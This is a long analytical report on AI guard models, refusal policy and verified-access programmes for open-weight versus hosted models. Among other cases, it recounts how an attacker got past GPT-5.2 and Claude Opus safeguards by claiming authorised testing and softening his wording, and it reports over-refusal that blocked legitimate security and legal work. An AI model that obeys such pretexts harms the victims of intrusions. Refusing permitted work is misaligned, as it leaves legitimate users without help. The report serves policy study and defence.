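| WildGuard 7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

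Qwen3Guard scored best overall, but its score also fell the most on new prompts. Young suspects that some guards had seen the public prompts in training, but he can't prove it, and the new prompts may have been harder.

Some of the new prompts were also ambiguous. In one, a person who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the customer's supplier database. Another asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, meaning tricks that persuade people to give up access. Young presents both as disguised attacks, but a security trainer could ask the second as part of routine work. Part of the drop to 33.8% may therefore come from prompts that a security team would want allowed, and the score doesn't distinguish these from real misses.

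False alarms would cause trouble sooner. The earlier staffing example assumed that the fiction service's guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, but Qwen3Guard did not pass 8.8% of Young's harmless prompts. At that rate, and with 82% of harmful messages caught, the service would have 8,873 flags a day instead of 1,089. It would need about 69 moderators instead of eight or nine, and would still miss 18 of the day's 100 harmful messages. A small company would not hire that many moderators, so it would make the guard less strict or stop reviewing its flags.

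Two guards, Nemotron Safety 8B and the smaller Granite model, sometimes answered prompts instead of classifying them (in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, respectively), and some of those answers were harmful. A deployer's software should therefore treat anything other than a recognised verdict as an error and never show the guard's text to users. The instruction template also affects a guard's accuracy, which ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% for Google's ShieldGemma 2B on the same prompts.

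Guards also check the main model's answers, and their makers' own comparisons put the best ones at similar levels. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, Qwen3Guard 8B averages 83.6 on public tests of answers and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b averages 80.9. These are F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of harmful answers caught) and precision (the share of flags that are correct):

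F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard with 84% precision and 84% recall has an F1 score of 84. If half the answers in the test were harmful, it would wrongly flag 16% of the harmless ones. A guard's average score can also differ widely from its scores on individual tests, which ranged from 63.8 to 93.8 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

Some of that spread comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that public tests and guard models apply inconsistent policies, so a guard can lose points for following a rule the deployer would prefer. For the fiction service, a low score on a test that treats all erotica as unsafe might count in a guard's favor.

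### Guards on professional work

Guards do worst when the harm depends on professional judgement. *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) presents 275 harmful assignments for AI agents across 51 occupations. In one, a lawyer wants a memo that plays down a client's legal risks so the firm can keep a lucrative account. In another, a social worker wants a report on a child that leaves out his aggressive behaviour. Neither assignment contains a word that a general-purpose guard would be likely to flag.

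The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught 50.5% of the harmful assignments, and Qwen3Guard 8B caught 10.9%. Qwen3Guard's fixed categories probably explain much of the gap, and most other guards also have fixed categories. *TRACE* (2026) lists the Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard families as offering neither custom categories nor explanations, and gpt-oss-safeguard as offering both.

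None of these guards is likely to catch a dishonest memo at a law firm. A supervising lawyer might, which is another reason to have a person review work before it leaves the firm.

Medical safeguards need to direct people to safe advice as well as block harmful answers. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 risky medical queries to 15 models and also tested four guards. The queries cover subjects such as covert poisoning, overdose and dangerous drug combinations, often in plausible clinical language. The guards reduced some failures, but their blocking was brittle and they did little to steer people towards safe advice. A blank refusal doesn't tell a parent asking about a swallowed poison to call the poisons line immediately.

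The hospital should also be careful about what it counts as a failure, because emergency doctors need some details that would be unsafe to give the public. A guard with a perfect score on this benchmark might therefore be too restrictive for a toxicology ward.

### Two layers together

A model's refusals and a guard can cover for each other. If an attack gets past the model with probability a, and the guard catches a share c of the resulting harmful answers, the chance of a harmful answer reaching the user is:

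chance per attempt = a × (1 − c)

Suppose the fiction service runs Llama 3.3, which failed in 87% of Cisco's hostile conversations, behind a guard that catches 82% of harmful answers. Attacks would then succeed in about 16% of hostile conversations. If the guard caught only a third of harmful answers, as it might with unfamiliar disguises, 58% would succeed. Both figures assume that the guard catches the same share regardless of which disguise fooled the model. A disguise that works on the model will often work on the guard too, so the true figures could be higher.

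Even a 16% success rate per attempt is too high if people can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 82% (1 − 0.84¹⁰, using the unrounded rate). Suspending an account after two or three serious flags would cut that chance sharply, but AI Dungeon has given up this protection for private stories.

### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Many deployers fine-tune an open model on their own field, and this can weaken its refusals even when every training example is harmless. Researchers have known this since 2023. The medical benchmark gives a sense of how much the effect may vary among models that people can download today:

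| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful detail |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (general) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Aloe Beta 8B (medical) | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (general) | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Aloe Beta 7B (medical) | 22.6% | 19.1% |

The four Llama models in the table have rates of unsafe answers ranging from 1.6% to 61.2%. Medical training may not have caused all of the difference, because developers can build a medical model from a raw version that has had little or no refusal training and so has few refusals to lose. The cause hardly matters to a clinic choosing a model, since it gets the unsafe answers either way.

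*RefusalGuard* (2026) isolates the effect better because it starts each experiment from the same model. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on medical exam questions substantially reduced its refusals of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on general instructions cut the refusal rate to between 60.5% and 65.5%. The paper proposes a gentler method that preserves more refusals, with slightly lower performance on the new task.

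Security training can do similar damage. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) fine-tuned several open models on security data and found that all of them became less resistant to attack. Llama 3.1 8B's score against prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15. Researchers have studied legal training less, so a law firm that fine-tunes a model on court opinions can't be sure whether the model's refusals will survive.

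Recent work tries to identify which harmless fine-tuning examples weaken a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites evidence that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to weaken it most. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points to research in which training on harmless examples weakened safety when those examples resembled harmful ones in the model's internal processing. Both findings are a problem for hospitals, because clinical notes contain many lists and a model may process notes about overdoses much as it would process instructions for one.

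Fine-tuning also makes safety test results less consistent, so a single good result after training isn't reassuring. The hospital should run the same tests several times before fine-tuning and several times after.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. Some kinds of harmless training, but not all, weakened refusals. Even when a model refused less, a simple detector could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones by reading the model's internal activity. Self-hosting deployers could in principle add such a detector as an extra guard. Customers of a hosted model can't do this because they have no access to its internal activity. Nobody has yet shown how well the idea works in a hospital or a law firm.

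### Servers left open to the internet

Some self-hosting deployers leave their models exposed to the internet, a more basic failure than choosing the wrong guard. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 internet-facing computers running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting models. Nearly half could use tools, so a stranger who reached one might be able to make it run code or contact other systems. At least 201 ran models with standing instructions to drop their safety rules.

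The count includes hobbyists' home machines as well as companies' servers, so it doesn't measure the share of businesses that make this mistake. It does show that a private model offers little protection if its owner lets outsiders connect to it. A guard in the hospital's chat application doesn't stop someone who connects directly to the model.

Open servers can also leak what users write. In April 2025 the security company UpGuard described about 400 exposed servers running llama.cpp, another self-hosting program. Of these servers, 117 were leaking prompts. Over 24 hours UpGuard collected around 1,000 messages, including many from sexual role-play. Five of the 108 role-play scenarios involved children. UpGuard could not tell which companies, if any, ran the servers.

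The leak let strangers read users' private fantasies and revealed that nothing had stopped the model from taking part in scenes of child sexual abuse. AI Dungeon had both kinds of failure in 2021, when it still depended on OpenAI, so using a hosted model does not guarantee protection against them.

### Health chatbots and company surveys

The most useful audit of health chatbots compares types of service but does not separate open from hosted models. Brewster and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Network Open*) messaged 25 chatbots while posing as teenagers facing three health emergencies, including suicidal thoughts and sexual assault. General assistants such as ChatGPT responded appropriately in 83% of conversations, and companion chatbots did so in 22%.

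Companion services usually set their own characters and rules, so the gap suggests that many handle emergencies badly when safeguards are left to them. But companions also have a different purpose, and a character built to be a devoted boyfriend may stay in role when it should send a teenager to a hospital. The audit can't show whether open weights made any difference, and it provides little evidence about a self-hosted assistant for doctors.

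IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 13% of the organisations it studied had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Sixty-three percent either had no policy for governing AI or were still writing one. Every organisation in the study had recently had a data breach of some kind, so better-run companies are probably under-represented. The figures also cover both hosted and self-hosted AI, so although they fit Maor's warning about neglected risks, they can't show that deployers of open weights are more careless than other companies.

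### Character.AI

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, is the best-known example of a company whose own safeguards failed users. It used largely its own models and had not left a hosted model for open weights. But like a self-hosting deployer, it had to decide what its characters could say and enforce that itself, with no outside provider to block a conversation.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself that February after months of intense conversations with one of its characters. Other families brought similar suits. They alleged that the characters had drawn children into sexual or emotionally dependent relationships and had responded badly when they mentioned self-harm. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle several of the cases, so no trial established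 how far the chatbot had contributed to the deaths.

The company added many of its protections after the harm had occurred. In late 2024 it introduced a separate model for teenagers and messages that directed users at risk to a suicide helpline. A year later it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, effectively admitting that filters alone weren't enough for children.

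The case suggests that a role-play service on open weights needs to filter for harm that builds up over a whole conversation. A guard that judges messages one at a time could pass every message in a conversation that isolates a lonely teenager over several months. The guard tests above wouldn't reveal this problem, because their longest conversations last only a few minutes.

### How hosted safeguards compare

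Attackers can also bypass the safeguards on hosted models. UK AISI tested more than 30 leading models for its first trends report and got past the safeguards of every one, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The institute also found that safeguards seemed to be improving, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Providers have since added stricter classifiers, including the ones that blocked so many biology requests on Fable 5.

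Hosted models are not consistently safer than open ones in ordinary professional work. In the occupational tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents running on the open DeepSeek V3.2 acted unsafely in 62% of the harmful assignments. Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 76%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 33% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 22%. For a law firm moving to an open model, the change in safety may therefore depend largely on which hosted model it leaves.

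The medical results are also mixed. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the risky queries, GPT-5.5 to 4.1% and Grok 4.3 to 8.7%. The unaltered Llama 3.1 8B, at 1.6%, did better than GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. But it also refused up to 69% of paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments, so its low rate may partly reflect excessive refusal.

Providers have the clearest advantage in the fields where they have concentrated their classifiers. On CAISI's biology questions, the American hosted models revealed less than any of the Chinese open models. A provider can also fix a weakness for all its customers at once and look for someone who makes the same suspicious request from several accounts. Anthropic found the scientists it cut off in September because their requests passed through its systems, whereas a laboratory running its own model would have had to notice them itself.

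### Without a before-and-after study

No published study appears to compare the same deployer before and after a move to open weights. Such a comparison would keep the users and the work the same, unlike the evidence above. Without one, nobody can say how often a move makes a service less safe, or by how much.

The government tests come closest to answering this question, because they set the same tasks for hosted models with safeguards and downloaded models without any. They show roughly how much protection a deployer loses if it adds no safeguards of its own. A careful deployer should lose less, and one that fine-tunes carelessly or leaves its server open could lose more. The tests also measure what a hostile user could obtain, and the number of hostile users varies enormously between services.

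This makes some moves to open weights easier to justify than others. Hugging Face gave a few of its own engineers a model that would read attack logs, and better refusals would have added little protection. A public role-play service has thousands of anonymous users, some of them children, and would rely on guards that miss a fifth of known attacks and perhaps most unfamiliar ones. The hospital falls between the two, because its doctors are identifiable and mostly well-intentioned, but its main risk is probably a confident wrong answer about a dose, which no guard in these tests was designed to catch.

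## Can verified access keep legitimate users on hosted models?

Verified access can probably keep established security teams on hosted models. It helps much less for people in an emergency, very small testing firms, and companies whose own customers prompt the model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many applicants it rejects or how often approved users are still blocked, so the best evidence is the programmes' terms and reports from a few users.

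### How Anthropic's programme works

In April 2026, Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes safeguards for vetted security professionals. The programme began with a single level of access to the Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic merged it with Project Glasswing, which had given access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest family of models for hacking, to organisations that secure critical software. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, so members may already know the model.

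Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". There are now three levels of access:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
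| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual shows an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Defense applicants must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 they will need phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer be allowed to use long-lived API keys.

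Red Team applicants need company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks on staff. Specialized applicants must also have single sign-on and malware protection, and Anthropic reviews each Specialized application with the US government.

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage, election interference, and anything the user openly describes as malicious. Biology safeguards also stay in place, so a security team at a drug company could still trigger them.

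Members must let Anthropic retain their data, but organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme with zero retention for internal work.

Approval alone usually doesn't activate the access. On the API, an administrator has to assign it to a workspace other than the default. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to an applicant in September, warned that approval covered only one Anthropic organisation. A company's Claude and API accounts count as separate organisations, so a team could be approved on one and still be blocked on the other.

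### An incident responder

Suppose intruders enter a retailer's network on a Friday evening, and Claude's classifier blocks the analyst trying to read the attack log. Her work fits the Defense tier. If the account's owner applies at once and Anthropic meets its target, she gets access on Sunday evening. By comparison, Hugging Face finished its log analysis within hours once it had a model that would do the work.

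Some applicants have waited less. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes how Opus 5.5 stopped during a coding session and the older Opus 4.8 took over. He completed verification that day. A researcher at AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved in the afternoon. Both applied before the October changes, and people who are approved quickly may be more inclined to write about it.

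The analyst would wait longer if she worked for an outside response firm, because work for clients counts as external use. The firm can apply for external use only after Anthropic has approved it for internal use. Anthropic aims to decide those applications in about a week. A retailer that reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock might not be able to join, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of flagged traffic that the programme requires by default. For now, only organisations with a retention exemption can use the programme there.

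The retailer could avoid most of this by applying for verified access before an incident. That would cost far less than keeping a tested open model on its own servers, which Hugging Face recommends. But the provider would still receive the stolen passwords in the logs.

### A small testing firm

A firm of four penetration testers that has been in business for eighteen months would need the Red Team tier, because Defense doesn't cover attacking a client's systems.

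As professional proof, a firm needs only an accreditation in its own name or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A firm with neither must show that it has been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, and have at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

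This firm can probably manage that. It then waits two weeks or more for the tier and about another week for permission to serve clients. During the first wait, it can use Defense access if it qualifies. Under the conditions for client work, clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. This shouldn't change much for the firm, since its staff would run the model and give clients a finished report, which is how penetration testers normally work.

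A firm that opened six months ago would fail the one-year requirement, and a consultant working alone would fail the two-tester requirement. Either could still qualify by reporting a flaw in public software and being credited under the firm's name. Otherwise, they are limited to Defense, however skilled they are. An open-weight model may then be the only practical way for them to get AI help with exploits.

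### A vendor whose customers prompt the model

The third applicant sells a security assistant that lets customers ask their own questions, such as whether an attacker could really exploit a flaw on their server. Anthropic calls this an unconstrained product and isn't yet accepting applications for this type. If the vendor used its own access to serve customers without approval, it could lose its membership.

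Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user has much less room to steer the model towards an attack when they receive only a list of suggested patches Mythos wrote than when they can prompt it directly.

The vendor could therefore rebuild its assistant so that customers press a button and get a fixed type of result. Anthropic accepts applications for such products, but only for defensive work and with data retention on. The vendor might also ask its customers to verify themselves. Anthropic lets users of some third-party platforms built on Claude apply through those platforms for Defense or Red Team access, though it's unclear which products count as platforms.

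Security vendors that have announced they have verified access say they use it internally. According to *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026), ArmorCode's research and engineering teams use it. Escape, which sells automated offensive testing, says its access is for research. Of the three applicants, the vendor with a chat product has the strongest reason to use open weights, because Anthropic can't learn who the vendor's customers are by verifying the vendor.

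### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue, for defensive work, and Red, for authorised attacks and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

An unapproved user who asks for a working exploit may see a warning that points to the programme, or the model may offer something safer. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for a flaw in React, a widely used web library, but offered to write a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. The scanner could be enough for a defender who only needs to know which servers to patch.

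According to OpenAI, Blue access reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Red members get fewer refusals on those newer models. Red also includes the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval. An independent researcher can therefore get a better model from Anthropic, whose Defense tier includes Mythos 5.2.

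OpenAI is stricter about how individuals sign in. They must register a physical security key, and a passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. The requirement protects the programme against stolen accounts, but members who lose all their keys and recovery codes may be locked out permanently.

OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval, so members may be able to get zero retention, but not automatically. It bars members from using Daybreak in anything customer-facing and sends companies with such products to a partner programme.

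### Access for biologists

Fable 5.1 still passes professional biology work to Anthropic's Opus models. The Life Sciences Verification Program is meant to give biologists access to Mythos 5.1 instead, with safeguards designed for research and development. Anthropic built it with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by August 2026. In September, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described it as invitation-only. The life sciences programme is much less developed than the security programme, which has published tiers, evidence requirements and review targets.

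Verified access could also make research easier to reproduce. If a classifier sends some steps of an analysis to a different model, another laboratory repeating the work may get a different mix of models. IntuitionLabs advises scientists to record the exact model names and every fallback.

OpenAI's biology terms cover work including clinical and public-health work, vaccine development, genomics and supervised teaching. The emergency department with the castor-bean patient might fit OpenAI's programme, although it doesn't fit Anthropic's. But OpenAI says its life-science access is for select institutions that have service agreements with it, so a small start-up or an independent scientist may not get in. OpenAI also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls.

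### Z.ai and GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a temporary version of verified access. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing and limited the model's most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). Ordinary subscribers could use the hosted model during the delay, on plans starting at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

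Z.ai had some reason for caution. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models can build attacks on real software, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

The restrictions ended when the weights came out in late August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would then be unable to control how people used or altered the model. The licence is close to the permissive MIT licence, except that companies above a $10 billion threshold need Z.ai's permission for some uses (noze's *GLM-5.3*). The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, but this doesn't measure the number of users because one company may download the same file many times.

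A two-week delay gives selected defenders time to find and fix flaws before everyone has the model. It does nothing to keep users on a hosted service. Once the model is released, every firm that fails Anthropic's or OpenAI's checks has a fairly strong alternative that requires no application.

### The case for checking users

Verification gives the provider information that a prompt can't, because an identity check is harder to fake than a typed claim. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) points out that a filter can't determine who owns the code. Users can say they own it, but so can anyone else, and such claims were associated with more refusals in the student defence competition.

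To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose criminals send one in 50 requests for working exploits from unverified accounts, but only one in 2,000 from verified ones. Blocking every such request would stop 49 legitimate requests for each criminal one among unverified accounts, and 1,999 among verified accounts. The same rule might therefore be defensible for unverified users but unreasonable for verified ones.

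Verifying a tester's identity doesn't prove they have permission to test a particular system. A certified tester could attack a system no client has asked them to test, and the provider can't check each contract. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority approves every test in advance, but Anthropic has to rely on that confirmation, at least until something looks wrong.

If a member misuses the access, Anthropic can use the retained data to find the requests and then withdraw the access, whereas nobody outside a company can see what it does with downloaded weights. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters.

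ExploitBench scores suggest that members also get a stronger model for the hardest work. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure shows that vetted access is useful to some defenders, but not how many of those flaws they would have found with an open model. Z.ai publicly lists 2,436 vulnerabilities that it attributes to its GLM models.

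### Complaints about the programmes

The wait matters most to people who didn't expect to need the programme. Anthropic says ordinary code review and fixing known problems shouldn't require it, but its safeguards stopped the engineer behind ./techtipsy from making a one-line security fix to his own product. KIberblick reports that he then finished the analysis with GLM-5.3, an open-weights model hosted in the EU.

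Even same-day approval would have been a poor remedy for him, because the work that was wrongly flagged is work Anthropic allows everyone to do. He also might not have qualified. The Defense tier is meant for people who regularly do security work and for groups such as open-source maintainers and bug hunters, and he was a product engineer checking his own code.

Both companies still block some requests from approved users. OpenAI lists requests that are "too ambiguous to safely complete" among the reasons. A team that has spent weeks applying for access may still need a backup model for blocked requests.

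OpenAI has also removed access by mistake, when a technical error in its verification process revoked some individual Blue members' approval. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their approval. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic at least lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

Teams outside the United States have faced further limits. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reported that Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US organisations after the export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended. In September, Mythos 5.1 was also limited to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access. The October terms don't include that restriction. Daybreak still isn't available in every region, and OpenAI's guidance doesn't list the excluded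 regions.

Data retention is awkward when the material is as sensitive as a security review, which lists ways to attack a company's product. KIberblick advises German-speaking teams to involve their data protection and security officers before accepting the terms. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* suggested that the US government might see retained data, because Anthropic's 30-day retention period matched the period in a White House order. But that order concerned companies sharing their models, not their customers' prompts, with the government, so the match is weak evidence.

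Anthropic plans to offer enterprise customers storage that they control, where their own staff would do any human review by default. This could address most of the privacy complaint for large companies, but it wouldn't help individual researchers.

The provider's discretion is harder to fix. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. A security company without access may be unable to match a rival that has it. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans code with Mythos, so it decides what access to give companies whose products may compete with its own. These accounts contain no evidence that it has favoured itself, but under the current terms a vendor with a chat product has to wait for access while Anthropic's scanner is on sale.

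A deployer that builds its business on verified access also depends more on the provider than before. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. With open weights, a company can keep running the same model without passing any checks for as long as its hardware lasts.

### How many users stay or return?

The only public figure for the size of OpenAI's programme seems to be a second-hand report from AlgeriaTech News that it had reached "thousands of verified defenders" around May 2026. Anthropic had given more than 200 companies and governments access to Mythos Preview by June. Without the number of applications, neither figure is enough to calculate an approval rate.

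No one has published figures on how often approved members still get blocked, or how many users came back from open weights after approval. The closest evidence is the accounts by van de Meer and AppSec Santa, which describe people who stayed after a block, not people who left and returned.

Improving the ordinary safeguards may retain more users than verification does. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut cyber interventions in Claude Code by about 60% per session on average and began allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities, though not to build exploits, without requiring users to apply. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Perla has a commercial interest in people using several models, but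 the problem he reports is everyday interruptions, which a programme for security specialists would do little to prevent.

### Lawyers and novelists

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to offer comparable verified access for lawyers or novelists. The sign-up page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* mentions only cybersecurity and life sciences research.

In law, the reason can't be a lack of proof, because bar associations keep registers of their members, and checking one would be easier than judging a penetration tester's skill. The reason is more likely to be technical. Cyber and biology blocks come largely from separate classifiers, which a provider can loosen for one account. Refusals to summarise a court judgment that describes violence seem to come mostly from the model's own training, so there may be no filter to loosen. A provider could train a model to be more open with verified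 lawyers, much as OpenAI can make Astra stricter with flagged users.

Lawyers might not want verified access under the same conditions. A programme that required the provider to keep a defendant's files would worsen the confidentiality problem that already leads many firms to self-host.

Providers can't check novelists against a professional register, because none exists and anyone can start a novel. For erotica, the relevant check is the user's age, and the nearest equivalent to verified professional access would have been OpenAI's adult mode for verified adults, which it shelved. Verification wouldn't lift Claude's ban on explicit sex. A crime writer shouldn't need special access to write a murder scene, and being a novelist doesn't justify getting a working poison recipe.

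## How should providers set refusal policy when users can leave?

Providers should keep strict refusals for harmful work that only their strongest models can do, and loosen them where an open-weight model already does the work about as well. Refusing what anyone can get from a free download stops few criminals, and it delays legitimate users or drives them away. Researchers have measured open models' security capabilities well enough for providers to apply this rule roughly. In biology, the evidence is more limited and the possible harm is much greater.

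Providers that offer verified access still need a default refusal policy, because most people who meet a refusal haven't applied for that access.

### The dispute over strict refusals

Hugging Face and Andrew Ng argue that strict refusals hinder defenders without stopping attackers. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while hosted models' guardrails blocked the company's own investigation. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng compares a language model to a hammer, which helps or harms depending mostly on how people use it. He also cites the investor David Sacks, who sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway.

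The best evidence for this side comes from a hacker who had little trouble with hosted models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS Research eventually obtained his working files, which he had left on a compromised server. He had told the models he was doing authorised testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the wording, insisted he had permission, and got what he wanted.

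Older models refused student defenders more often when the students truthfully said they were authorised. A rule that relies on what users say about themselves can therefore block honest users as well as help dishonest ones. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate testing from crime without knowing the user's intent, and that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle. He argues that governments should focus on securing computer systems instead.

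Anthropic can reasonably reply that the hacker used ordinary models, while its strictest limits apply to its strongest ones. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) sets out the company's case. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than five months after Anthropic announced that model, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

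On this view, a limit can be worthwhile even if it is temporary. For example, someone who downloads a capable model in September can't exploit a flaw that a bank repaired in May.

Anthropic's findings on misuse of its models give the argument some support. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the hackers the company caught between December 2025 and August 2026 used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected, Fable 5 had been out for less than three months, and few people had access to Mythos.

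Ng's side can answer that a head start is worth less than it looks, because published fixes also help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. When defenders rush to fix more flaws, they give attackers more of these fixes to work from.

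The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Ng would still have models refuse clearly criminal requests, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too. Their remaining disagreement is mostly factual and concerns how much extra harm attackers do once a strong model is free to download.

The release of GLM-5.3 has become a kind of experiment on that question. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine, since GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little had changed. A run of critical flaws was then disclosed in widely used software such as PHP and GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands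 by his claim but admits to being nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. The flaws don't settle the matter, because disclosures rise when defenders use AI to find bugs as well as when attackers do.

### A simple model of a block

A little arithmetic helps to show what the dispute depends on. Suppose a provider is deciding whether to block one type of request:

benefit = M × h × (1 − m × c)

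cost = L × [(1 − e) × v + e × (k + r)]

M malicious users would each do harm h with the hosted model. A share m of them switch to a substitute that is c times as useful. The block also affects L legitimate users, and a share e of them leave. Those who stay each lose value v, while those who leave each lose k by switching, and their weaker safeguards cause harm r.

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten malicious users would each do 100 units of harm, but a block makes half of them switch to a substitute that is 80% as useful and stops the rest. The block therefore prevents 600 units of harm. There are also 1,000 legitimate users, 30% of whom leave, with v = 0.5, k = 0.2 and r = 0.3. The resulting loss is 500 units, so the block is narrowly worth having.

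Now suppose open models improve, so that 80% of the malicious users switch and the substitute is 90% as useful. The benefit of the block falls to 280 while the loss to legitimate users stays at 500, so the provider should either drop the block or make it more precise. If a better classifier affected only 500 legitimate users, the loss would fall to 250 and the block would be worthwhile again. As substitutes improve, a block has to affect fewer legitimate users to remain worthwhile.

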